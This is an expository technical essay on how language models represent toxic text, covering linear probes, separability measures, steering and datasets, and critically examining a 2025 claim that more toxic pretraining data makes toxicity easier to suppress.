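# Linear separability and entanglement of toxicity representations in language models

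## How language models represent toxic text, and what is claimed about it

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the network on a very large body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its weights until it predicts well. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. Developers then make the base model usable through further training, called post-training, which includes training it to stop producing abusive text.

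Web text contains a lot of rude, hateful and abusive language, which researchers call toxicity. A model that has learned to predict such text can also write it. A simple classifier can often tell whether a sentence is toxic using only the numbers inside the model as it processes the sentence. It is less clear how the model stores this information, and whether the way it is stored affects how easily toxicity can be removed later. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that, contrary to common practice, developers who want a polite model may do better to leave some toxic text in the training data, because a model that has read more of it stores toxicity more separately from other concepts.

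### Activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as reading from this vector and adding its output back in. At any depth, the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers is called the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector that the model computes at a given layer and token position, either in the residual stream or in one of the parts that feed into it.

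Those parts include the attention heads, several of which run in parallel in each layer. A head reads from the residual stream of one token and writes to that of another, so the name of a religious group early in a sentence can affect what the model computes at the last word. A single head works in a small space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and some of the toxicity experiments train a separate classifier on each head.

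Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no preferred axes. If the whole space were rotated, and the matrices that read from it and write to it were rotated to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no special reason to expect the 412th number in the vector to mean anything by itself, and it is more natural to look for meaning in directions.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that concepts correspond to directions. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, reviews the work behind it. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) repeats the standard illustration from word vectors, in which the vector for "men" minus the vector for "women" is close to "king" minus "queen". The shared offset acts as a direction for gender.

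Reading a concept from an activation then takes one dot product. Suppose a model had only three dimensions and its toxicity direction were the unit vector v = (0.6, 0, 0.8). For some insult, the activation at the last word might be h = (2, −1, 3). The reading is

v · h = (0.6 × 2) + (0 × −1) + (0.8 × 3) = 3.6.

A polite sentence with the activation (1, 4, −0.5) would score 0.2. A rule that flags every score above 2 would tell the two apart. Such a rule is a linear probe if its direction and threshold are fitted to labelled examples. The middle number doesn't affect either score because v is zero there, so the model could use that dimension for something else without changing the toxicity score.

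There is decent evidence that such directions exist for toxicity. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe on GPT-2's last-layer residual stream, averaged over all the tokens of a text. The probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) fitted the same kind of probe to several models. Subtracting the probe direction from the activations during generation made the output less toxic.

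Describing toxicity as a single direction is a simplification. *Projecting Out the Malice* (2026) compared toxic directions across the layers of GPT-2 and found that some nearly coincide while others differ. When translated into vocabulary, the directions from the middle layers gave swearwords, and those from the last layers gave single letters and words like "the". *From Directions to Cones* (2025) reports that removing the difference of means, the average activation on toxic statements minus the average on benign ones, did not control toxicity. The model stopped refusing explicitly but still did not write toxic text. The direction may have captured part of the model's tendency to refuse.

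*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they treat as the same. We can begin with the modest version, which is that at some layer there is a direction along which toxic text tends to score higher than other text.

### What counts as toxic

In practice, a text counts as toxic if a classifier or human raters label it toxic. The usual classifier is Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw has run since 2017. It gives a short text a score between 0 and 1. Perspective API's *How it Works* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) note in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the labelling rules behind the classifier were looser, because either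 rudeness or the expected effect on the discussion was enough for a comment to be labelled toxic.

Researchers dispute what a score of, say, 0.7 means. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, read it as a probability, because Jigsaw calibrates the model, and they count anything above 0.5 as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw normalises the scores against an artificial collection in which half the comments are toxic, unlike any real body of text. Comparing two models requires only that more toxic text get higher scores, which Gehman and colleagues tested in a small check. Their own judgements correlated with the scores at 0.83 on 100 web documents. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, the relevant case for experiments that grade a model's output, the correlation was only 0.65.

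Some of Perspective's errors are systematic. In Jigsaw's early tests, it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it also flags African American English too often and misses hatred that takes background knowledge to recognize. Jigsaw has also retrained the model without announcing every change. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, while 232 went the other way. Perspective scores from papers of different years are therefore hard to compare, though comparisons within one paper are safer. Researchers won't be able to rescore text after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as the last day of service. Hartmann and colleagues have published scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, so some of the old results will still be open to inspection.

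### The test collections

Of the three datasets that recur in the experiments, ToxiGen (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) least resembles ordinary abuse. It contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, which GPT-3 wrote by continuing from example sentences of the same kind. About half the statements about each group are toxic and half are benign, so a classifier cannot do well by treating every mention of a minority as hostile. It cannot do well by spotting bad words either, because 98.2% of the statements contain no slur or swearword; a typical toxic one says that a group was bred for sport and not much else.

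By default, a statement is labeled toxic if the examples in its prompt were toxic, but GPT-3 did not always follow those examples. In a small comparison, human raters agreed that the output was toxic for only about two thirds of the toxic prompts under ordinary sampling. Hartvigsen and colleagues therefore also collected human ratings from 1 (clearly benign) to 5 (very offensive). On their main validation set of 792 statements, all three raters agreed 55% of the time, and at least two agreed 93% of the time. Hartvigsen and colleagues count a statement as toxic if its rating is above 3 and ambiguous if it is exactly 3. Li and colleagues use a threshold of 2.5 when they ask a model to detect toxicity, which moves the ambiguous statements into the toxic class.

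RealToxicityPrompts tests whether a model continues a prompt with toxic text. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, drawing 25,000 from each quarter of the Perspective toxicity scale. They cut each sentence in half and used the first half, about 12 tokens long on average, as the prompt. About 22,000 of the prompts are toxic themselves. When GPT-2 was given 25 attempts at each of the non-toxic prompts, it produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of them.

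The Jigsaw comments are older than ToxiGen's statements, and their toxicity is more explicit. They come from Wikipedia talk pages. Human annotators marked each comment as toxic or not by majority vote, with further labels for obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on identity. The TensorFlow dataset catalogue lists 159,571 training comments and 63,978 test comments. Because people wrote these comments, and some contain swearing, a probe that does well on them may have learned something rather different from one that does well on ToxiGen.

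### The pretraining text: C4 and 4chan

Developers filter toxic text out of pretraining data because a model that learns to imitate its corpus will also imitate the abuse in it. Gehman and colleagues sampled from five pretrained models without a prompt, and each could produce text with a toxicity score above 0.5 within 100 attempts.

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a well-known product of such filtering. According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), its makers started from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed boilerplate, non-English text, and every document that contained even one word from a list of obscene or otherwise "bad" words. That left 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. Without the word list there would have been 198 billion tokens, so the list removed about a fifth of the text.

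The word list used to filter C4 is a crude rule. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the excluded documents into clusters by topic, and the largely sexual clusters held only 31% of them. Other clusters concerned medicine, law or politics. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. Hateful writing that avoids the listed words stays in the dataset. C4, which Li and colleagues use as their almost purely non-toxic text, is more accurately described as text with very little swearing.

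Li and colleagues take their toxic text from 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation. They cite *Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020), which collected 134.5 million posts from the forum's "Politically Incorrect" board between June 2016 and November 2019. Li and colleagues describe 4chan as almost completely toxic, but when Papasavva and colleagues used Perspective to score every post that contained text, only 37% scored above 0.5.

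Perspective scores each post in isolation and will miss coded insults, so the true share of toxic posts is probably higher. Still, Li and colleagues describe a corpus as having 10% toxic data when 10% of it comes from 4chan. The toxic share of that corpus might be closer to 4% by the 0.5 cut-off, if toxic and other posts are similar in length. The rest of the 4chan data is slang, politics and small talk that C4 also has little of, so adding 4chan to C4 changes more than the amount of abuse.

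### The argument in four premises

Part of the inspiration for Li and colleagues was the work of Lee and colleagues on GPT-2, which suggested that post-training leaves the machinery for toxic text in place and merely routes around it. If the knowledge is going to survive anyway, they reasoned, it may be better to have it in a form that is easy to find and suppress. They do not number their steps, but the reasoning comes apart into four premises:

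1. The more toxic text a model sees in pretraining, the more linearly separable toxicity becomes in its activations.
2. A model stores features that it sees rarely in directions that they share with other features.
3. The greater separability in premise 1 shows that toxicity has less of the sharing in premise 2.
4. Less sharing makes toxicity cheaper to steer and to erase.

A feature here is any property of the input that the model represents, such as "is an insult" or "mentions a religion". Linear separability is how well a flat boundary in activation space divides toxic from non-toxic examples, and it is usually measured by probe accuracy. Li and colleagues use the term "entanglement" for the sharing in premise 2. A feature's entanglement is the largest absolute cosine between its direction and any other feature's direction. A value of 0 means that no other feature overlaps with this one,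 and 1 means that some other feature lies along the same line.

Li and colleagues support each premise differently. For premise 1, they trained copies of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 with increasing amounts of 4chan data. For premise 2, they rely on the theory of superposition, which describes networks that must store more features than they have dimensions, and on a toy transformer small enough for them to measure every overlap between features. Premise 3 connects the first two. They measured entanglement in the toy model and probe accuracy in Olmo-1B, and they treat a rise in probe accuracy as a sign that entanglement has fallen.

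Premise 4 concerns the unintended effects of steering and concept erasure. Steering away from toxicity means adding a vector that points away from it to the activations while the model generates text. If the toxicity direction overlaps with the direction for "mentions a religion", steering also disturbs what the model represents about religion, and its writing may suffer. Concept erasure transforms activations or weights until a linear classifier can no longer read the concept from them. It should have the same problem, since deleting a direction also deletes part of everything that overlaps with it. Li and colleagues tested steering, prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, but not erasure, so that half of premise 4 extends their reasoning.

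The practical advice could be right even if the middle premises are false. Training on more toxic text might make a model easier to steer for a reason unrelated to overlap, such as toxic and non-toxic activations ending up further apart. Developers would then still have a reason to filter less, but the explanation in terms of shared directions would be wrong, and there would be no particular reason to expect more toxic text to help with erasure too.

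## What it means for toxicity to be linearly separable

Premise 1 in Li and colleagues' argument is that toxicity becomes more linearly separable as a model sees more toxic text. To define this exactly, take some texts, label each one toxic or non-toxic, and record one activation x per text at a fixed layer. The two classes are linearly separable if some vector w and some number b satisfy

w · x > b for every toxic text, and w · x < b for every non-toxic text.

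The points where w · x = b form the boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. The vector w, called the boundary's normal, is perpendicular to it.

Since the definition refers to a particular set of texts, toxicity can be linearly separable in a model's activations for the Jigsaw comments but not for ToxiGen's statements. Separability also depends on the layer and on how the activations of many tokens are reduced to one. Some researchers use the last token's activation, and others average over the whole text or the last few tokens.

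Some arrangements of toxic and benign texts can't be separated by a flat boundary. Suppose one coordinate is 1 when the wording is hostile and 0 when it is friendly, and another is 1 when the writer is ironic and 0 when the writer is sincere. A sincere insult (1, 0) is toxic, and so is sneering mock praise (0, 1). Sincere praise (0, 0) is benign, and so is a mock insult between friends (1, 1). The toxic points sit at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the benign points. A model could still make these four texts separable by computing a third coordinate, such as the product of the first two.

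### Measuring how separable two classes are

Few large datasets are perfectly separable, so researchers measure how close a dataset comes to being separable. The simplest measure is a probe's accuracy on held-out examples, which are labelled examples not used to train it. Accuracy depends on the threshold b and on the mix of classes. If one comment in ten is toxic, labelling every comment non-toxic is 90% accurate.

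The area under the ROC curve (AUC) avoids both problems. It is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic example gets a higher score w · x than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The discriminability index d′ is the distance between the average toxic score and the average non-toxic score, in units of the spread within each class. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, derives its relation to the AUC. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve with spread σ, and the two means are d′σ apart. The difference between a random toxic score and a random non-toxic one then follows a bell curve with mean d′σ and spread σ√2. The chance that this difference is positive is

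AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With equally large classes and the threshold halfway between the means, accuracy is Φ(d′/2).

| d′ | AUC | Accuracy with balanced classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 84% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 93% |
| 4 | 0.998 | 98% |

Doubling the separation, from a d′ of 2 to 4, adds less than 0.08 to the AUC. This matters when comparing models that are already good. For example, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) carried probes from one language model into another. The carried probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probes, but only 65–79% of their d′.

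Errors in the labels affect all of these measures. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) uses another toxicity classifier to score the model's responses, and labels a response toxic if its score is at least 0.5. A probe that matched these labels perfectly would also reproduce the classifier's mistakes.

### Why small datasets are separable under any labelling

Given enough dimensions, a flat boundary can split a small dataset perfectly even if the labels are coin flips. Thomas Cover proved in 1965 exactly how many labellings a boundary can realize. Pastore, Rotondo and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical learning theory of structured data*, state the theorem for p points in n dimensions and boundaries through the origin. The points must be in general position, which means that any n or fewer of them are linearly independent. Of the 2^p possible labellings, the number that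 are separable is

C(p, n) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose n−1) ].

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation, which adds the points one at a time. Each separable labelling of the first p points extends to at least one separable labelling of p + 1 points. It extends to two if some separating boundary passes exactly through the new point, because a tiny tilt then puts that point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(p, n−1) labellings have this property. Hence

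C(p+1, n) = C(p, n) + C(p, n−1),

and the formula follows by starting from a single point, which has two labellings.

Adding a threshold b is like adding a dimension, so the sum gets one more term. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives the resulting count as an upper bound. For four points in a plane, the count is 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that no line can separate are the one in the irony example and its reverse.

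With a threshold, every labelling of up to n + 1 points is separable. At 2(n + 1) points, half of all labellings are separable. Beyond that the share falls to zero, very abruptly if n is large.

A medium-sized GPT-2 has 1,024 dimensions in its residual stream, so a flat boundary can separate any 1,025 of its activations into any two groups, provided that they are in general position. Tsatsos trained probes on 450 prompts in spaces of 3,584 to 5,120 dimensions, where a probe could fit the training prompts perfectly even if their labels were random. A perfect training score would therefore not have been evidence that the model represents toxicity. Separation by chance is less likely for a single attention head with 128 dimensions, where half of all labellings of 258 examples are separable, but almost none are with a few thousand examples.

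Real activations are less random than the theorem's points. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that fewer labellings are separable when points are not in general position. Pastore and colleagues point out that if k of the coordinates never vary, the count applies with n − k in place of n. I don't expect this to make training accuracy a good measure, though, since tiny deviations are enough to put points in general position.

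Held-out accuracy is a better test, because a probe that has memorized random labels will do no better than chance on new texts. It can still mislead, because new texts reuse words from the training texts, and the probe may have memorized the labels of those words. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part of speech, so that "the" might always count as a verb. They then trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random ones. The gap of 26 points is the probe's selectivity. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could have got most of its accuracy by memorizing words, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

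*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still recommends comparing a probe's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy on random ones. For toxicity, the random labels would have to be assigned to something that recurs across texts. For instance, one could give each of ToxiGen's 13 minority groups a random label and test how well a probe learns it. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially when the probes were applied to a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. Low selectivity may just mean that a model encodes word identity well.

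### The probe's normal and the difference of means

Researchers use "the toxicity direction" to mean either of two vectors, the normal w of a trained probe or the difference of means Δμ.

The two are related through the within-class covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how activations vary among texts with the same label. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, then a logistic-regression probe, the usual kind, has the normal

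w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

in the limit of unlimited data, as *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient* (2014) states. The angle between w and Δμ is always below 90 degrees, but it can be large.

Suppose toxicity raises the first coordinate by 1 on average and does not change the second, so Δμ = (1, 0). Informality raises both coordinates and varies widely among both toxic and non-toxic texts. Within each class, each coordinate has variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula then gives a normal proportional to (1, −0.8), which is 39 degrees away from Δμ. The negative weight on the second coordinate offsets the effect of informality on the first, which raises d′ from 1 to 1.67 and the AUC from 0.76 to 0.88.

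The probe's weight vector points in the same direction as Δμ, the difference between the class means, when variation along Δμ within each class is uncorrelated with variation in every perpendicular direction. Otherwise the probe uses a direction along which the means are closer together but the scores vary less within each class. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) proves a version of this for logistic regression, showing that if two weight vectors give the same average scores, the one whose scores vary less fits the labels better.

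Sadeghi and Becker measured how much correcting for the covariance matters in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They had fewer examples than the thousands of dimensions, so the estimated covariance matrix Σ has no inverse, and they used (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ instead, where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ gives back the difference of means, Δμ, and a smaller one corrects more for the covariance. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best setting reached an AUC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the difference of means.

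The ranking changed when Sadeghi and Becker added the vectors to activations to change the model's behaviour. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21–64% of the effect of the difference of means when both disturbed unrelated text equally. For sentiment, the two worked about equally well. Neither concept is toxicity, but the informality example suggests why a good probe can be a poor steering vector. Adding (1, −0.8) to an activation also lowers the second coordinate, although toxicity never lowered it in the example.

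The choice of vector for toxicity also affects any measurement of entanglement. In the example, informality has the direction (0.8, 1). Its cosine is 0.62 with the difference of means and exactly 0 with the probe's normal. A claim that toxicity does or doesn't overlap with another feature therefore means little unless we know which vector represents toxicity.

### What toxicity probes respond to

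Lee and colleagues trained the GPT-2 probe in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* on 90% of an unusually large dataset of 561,808 Jigsaw comments. That is about 500 training comments per dimension, so memorization cannot explain the probe's 94% accuracy on the remaining 10%. How impressive that accuracy is depends on the mix of classes. With equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, it would correspond to a d′ of about 3.1, but if only a tenth were toxic, it would be four percentage points better than always answering "non-toxic".

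Lee and colleagues then looked for parts of the model that write in the probe's direction. Each layer of GPT-2 has a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately and adds a weighted sum of 4,096 fixed vectors to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues compared these vectors with the probe by cosine similarity and worked out which words the closest ones make more likely. One promotes swearwords, another words like "delusional" and "arrogant", and a third "disgrace" and "coward". So the probe's direction does correspond to vectors in the model's weights, though it apparently combines several kinds of abuse.

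In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced a toxicity probe's score back to its causes in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, which are approximate substitutes built from many rarely active features, so that they could follow each feature's contribution to the score. Two features in the first layer contributed most of the signal. One responds to insults about a person's intelligence or sanity and was active in roughly half of the prompts. The other responds to strong swearwords and slurs.

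At the first layer, a model has done little to combine words into a larger meaning, so this probe seems to mostly detect bad words. The training data may be partly responsible. Palit and colleagues used paired texts to control for keywords, but if the two texts in a pair share a topic, rude wording may be the main difference a probe can detect.

In *Characterizing Large Language Model Geometry Helps Solve Toxicity Detection and Generation*, Balestriero, Cosentino and Shekkizhar (2024) reached an AUC of 0.992 with a linear classifier on Llama-2-7B, against 0.82 for the best of six existing toxicity detectors. But the classifier's inputs were 224 summary statistics, seven from each layer, so the result does not establish a toxicity direction in activation space. A different kind of classifier that used only the first three layers reached 0.947, which suggests that much of the useful information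 is available in the early layers.

Comparing a probe with a classifier that uses only the text can show whether the probe detects more than vocabulary. Tsatsos did this for harmful requests, which are related to toxicity but not the same, since a polite request can be dangerous and an insult usually isn't a request. The training prompts came from XSTest, which includes alarming words in both classes: "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but the same question about a person is not. Probes on four base models clearly picked up more than vocabulary, with AUCs of 0.88–0.93 on types of prompt not used in training, compared with 0.73 for the best text-only classifier.

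Much of this advantage disappeared on prompts from another source, OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.67–0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of the benign prompts that merely sound harmful, compared with at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The threshold also transferred poorly, since a value of b that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation and will contain errors, but toxicity probes probably have this problem too.

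### Readable by a probe, or used by the model

A probe's success shows that a linear classifier can read the information from the model's activations. Finding out whether the model itself uses that information requires a causal test, in which researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output.

Palit and colleagues compared the features that drive the toxicity probe's score with those that drive the model's choice of next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the probe cut its average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the most likely next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the next token changed that token every time and left the average score at 101.8. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.2-1B.

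Some of this separation follows from how they chose the features, since they selected only features that the two groups did not share. When they removed the shared features instead, the score in Gemma fell by 66 points and the next token changed in 38% of cases. A single token is also a narrow test, because a model might keep the same next word and still write a less abusive paragraph.

Lee and colleagues did measure the toxicity of longer output. They subtracted the probe vector from GPT-2's last layer while it continued 1,199 prompts that tend to elicit very toxic text. The average Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, but the model became slightly worse at predicting Wikipedia text. This shows that the vector can influence what the model writes. It is weaker evidence that the model relies on a representation of toxicity, because a change at the last layer acts almost directly on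 word probabilities. The words that best match the vector are obscenities, so subtracting it may just make the model less likely to swear.

### Hate without slurs, quotation and reclaimed words

Implicit hate demeans people through coded or indirect language, so it is a good test of whether probes detect more than bad words. *SMARTER* (2025) describes the Latent Hate dataset, in which annotators sorted 4,153 implicitly hateful tweets into six kinds, including irony, stereotypes and claims that a group is inferior. ToxiGen also contains mostly implicit hate.

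*From Directions to Cones* used examples from ToxiGen and failed to control toxicity with a difference of means. The paper also tried a second vector, the difference between the activations of a model that writes toxic text and one that does not, but removing it made the output unintelligible. The goal was to build a concept cone, a set of perpendicular directions where each direction, and any mixture of them with non-negative weights, controls the behaviour. The paper could not train the cone because it had no working direction to start from.

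This is a negative result about control, and a probe might still have detected toxicity in the same activations. Refusal may have interfered, so repeating the experiment on base models would be useful. For now, the result is a reason not to assume that a direction found with swearing and insults will work for subtler hate.

*Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a little more evidence of a difference. It tested DExperts, which adjusts a model's word probabilities using two smaller models, one trained on toxic text and one on non-toxic text. A classifier rated all outputs safe on RealToxicityPrompts and 98.5% safe on ToxiGen. The gap is small, but it could be an underestimate if the classifier also misses coded language.

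Quotation poses the opposite difficulty. Palit and colleagues give the example of a harassment report that quotes an abusive message and then continues "The platform…", where a sensible next word is "removed". The model has to recognize the abuse without producing any. A linear probe adds up contributions, so a quoted slur raises the score as much as any other slur unless something else lowers it. Features for a neutral or factual tone may offset this, since Palit and colleagues found that they reduce the toxicity score. Whether the total should exceed the threshold depends on what the labels are for. A moderator may want to find quoted abuse, while a developer who wants a polite model may not object to it.

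Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, have the same structure. If the model represents the speaker's membership of the group, a probe can give the slur a positive weight and membership a negative one. The probe will learn these weights only if the training labels mark such uses as non-toxic. Labels can also make the membership weight positive, as suggested by early versions of Perspective, which rated "I am a gay man" as toxic.

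Irony is harder because it can make hostile wording harmless and friendly wording toxic. A linear probe cannot capture this with separate weights on wording and irony, so the model would have to compute their combination before the probe could detect it.

Toxicity can be linearly separable without being a single feature. If slurs and demeaning stereotypes had perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂, a probe with the normal u₁ + u₂ could separate both from benign text and look like one toxicity direction. Lee and colleagues describe their probe as an aggregate of the relevant signals, and when they decomposed the MLP vectors closest to it, they found separate components for general abuse and for sexual language. A rise in probe accuracy could therefore come from an improvement in just one component, and slurs are the obvious candidate in a model trained on more 4chan data.

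## Whether more toxic pretraining data makes toxicity more separable

Premise 1 is a causal claim, so testing it requires models that differ in how much toxic text they were trained on and in as little else as possible. Public models differ in architecture, data and length of training, so Li and colleagues trained their own. They found that toxicity probes were on average about one percentage point more accurate on the model with the most 4chan data, though something other than the extra toxicity could have caused the gain.

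### The training runs

Li and colleagues used Olmo-1B, part of a model family for which the Allen Institute for AI publishes the weights, training data and code. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, from none up to 25% of the data, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained two models on each of the six mixes, using different random seeds. Each run took up to 12 hours on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which is little compute by the standards of language-model research.

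If 4chan posts had replaced C4 documents, any weakness in the toxic models could have come from training on less of the ordinary text in C4. Holding C4 constant avoids this problem, but it means that the models with more toxic text also trained for longer.

The percentages are approximate. The largest corpus has 5.6 billion more tokens than the smallest, a difference equal to 22% of the largest corpus, or 28% of the amount of C4. Based on the Perspective scores of 4chan posts, the toxic share of the largest corpus may be closer to 8% than 25%. Li and colleagues still regard this mix as exaggerated, and chose it to make sure they went past the best value.

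Their description of the architecture doesn't match the published model. They give Olmo-1B 24 layers, 16 attention heads per layer and a residual stream of 1,024 dimensions, but *OLMo* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) lists 16 layers, 16 heads per layer and 2,048 dimensions for the 1B model. A model with the architecture they describe would have only about 350 million parameters. The medium-sized GPT-2 that Lee and colleagues probed has that same architecture, so the numbers may be a slip in the text, but the models may also have been smaller than their name suggests.

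This changes how many heads there were to probe (384 or 256), how many dimensions each head had (64 or 128), and what size of model the finding applies to. It can't explain the result if all twelve models had the same shape.

The difference in training length may matter more. Groeneveld and colleagues trained the published OLMo-1B on 2 trillion tokens, 80 to 100 times as many as were used to train any of these models.

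### The probe results

Li and colleagues recorded the activation of every attention head at the last token of each of 8,960 ToxiGen statements, which they labeled using human ratings. They trained one linear probe per head on 7,168 randomly chosen statements and measured its accuracy on the other 1,792. The training set is far too large for a single head's probe to separate by chance.

They report this only for the two extremes, the model trained on C4 alone and the one trained with 25% 4chan data. Average accuracy across heads was higher in the second model (p = 0.0002, 95% confidence interval for the difference 0.67 to 1.18). They give no unit for the interval, but it must be in percentage points, since accuracies between 0 and 1 cannot differ by 1.18.

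The distribution of accuracies also had a fatter right tail, meaning that more heads had unusually accurate probes, though Li and colleagues don't quantify the difference. They consider the fatter tail the more important finding because their steering method changes only the heads with the best probes.

A gain of 0.9 points is small. The average probe classified about 17 more of the 1,792 held-out statements correctly. For a head whose probe was 70% accurate on balanced classes, the gain would raise d′ from 1.05 to 1.10. The sampling error in a single head's accuracy is about 1.1 points, which is larger than the gain. Averaging over hundreds of heads removes much of this error, but not all of it, because many probes can misclassify the same difficult statements.

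Li and colleagues also found some supporting evidence across all six mixes. They gave each model four worked examples and asked it whether a ToxiGen statement was toxic, and the answers steadily improved as the share of 4chan data rose. They note that this fits an earlier finding by Longpre and colleagues that toxicity filters made models worse at identifying toxicity. But answers are indirect evidence about activations, because a model might contain the information all along and only get better at using it when asked.

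### Two models and several hundred heads

Li and colleagues do not name their statistical test, and their interval and p-value are inconsistent under an ordinary one. An interval from 0.67 to 1.18 implies a standard error of about 0.13, which would put the difference seven standard errors from zero and the p-value below one in a billion. A permutation test might explain the mismatch. It shuffles the accuracies between the two models many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. With 5,000 shuffles, the smallest p-value it can produce is about 0.0002, however strong the effect is.

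The more serious problem is that the test seems to count each attention head as a separate observation. The heads are not independent, because those in the same layer read the same residual stream, later heads read the output of earlier ones, and all the probes use the same statements. Comparing heads can establish that the two models differ, but any two models differ a little, so the difference may not come from the toxic data.

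For premise 1, the right unit of analysis is a training run. Two runs on identical data with different seeds will also differ in average probe accuracy, and we need to know by how much. A gain of 0.9 points is convincing if changing the seed typically moves the average by 0.1 points, but could easily be luck if it moves the average by 0.8. Li and colleagues trained models with second seeds but describe the probe comparison as one between two models, so they may not have checked how much the seed affects probe accuracy.

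Adding the second seeds at the two extremes would not be enough to settle the question. There are six ways to pick which two of four models are the toxic ones, so a perfect ranking would occur by chance one time in six. Probing all twelve models would be much more informative and would need no new training. The probability that both runs of each mix would beat both runs of the mix below it by chance is about one in 7.5 million.

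Probing the intermediate models would also show how separability changes as the proportion of toxic data grows. In the abstract of their conference paper, Li and colleagues write that the representation of toxicity becomes less entangled as that proportion increases. Results from only the two endpoints would fit either a steady rise or a jump at 5% followed by a plateau, and a developer deciding how strictly to filter would want to know which it is. Steering worked best in the 10% model. If probe accuracy kept rising up to 25% while steering got worse, separability could not fully explain steerability.

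Random variation between runs could explain the average gain, and perhaps the tail too, since a few heads may specialize in one run and not in another. It is less likely to explain the steady improvement in the models' answers across six mixes.

### What else the 4chan data changed

The models with the most 4chan data trained on 28% more tokens than the clean ones. Longer training usually improves a model's representations, so adding other text might have produced some of the same gain. Eight tests of reasoning and knowledge provide weak evidence against this, since mean accuracy was 0.52 for the clean mix and 0.51 for the 25% mix, with no trend in between. The extra 4chan tokens don't seem to have made the models better overall, although extra C4 might have.

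Li and colleagues compared models at equal token counts only on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan data to 32.8% at the 20% mix, and fell back to 31.4% at 25%. Comparing probes at equal token counts would remove the difference in training length, but the models would then differ in how much C4 they had read. If the sources were evenly mixed, a 25% model stopped after 20.1 billion tokens would have read only about 15.7 billion tokens of C4. A simpler control is to train a model on 25.7 billion tokens of C4 alone. If its probes also improved by 0.9 points, the gain would not come from the toxic data.

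Toxicity is harder to separate from the other differences between 4chan and C4. C4 consists of web pages, while the 4chan data consists of short posts in threads of about 40. Papasavva and colleagues describe the forum's slang, such as "anon" for another poster and "kek" for laughter. This difference in register probably did not help the probes much, because ToxiGen's statements are in fairly ordinary English.

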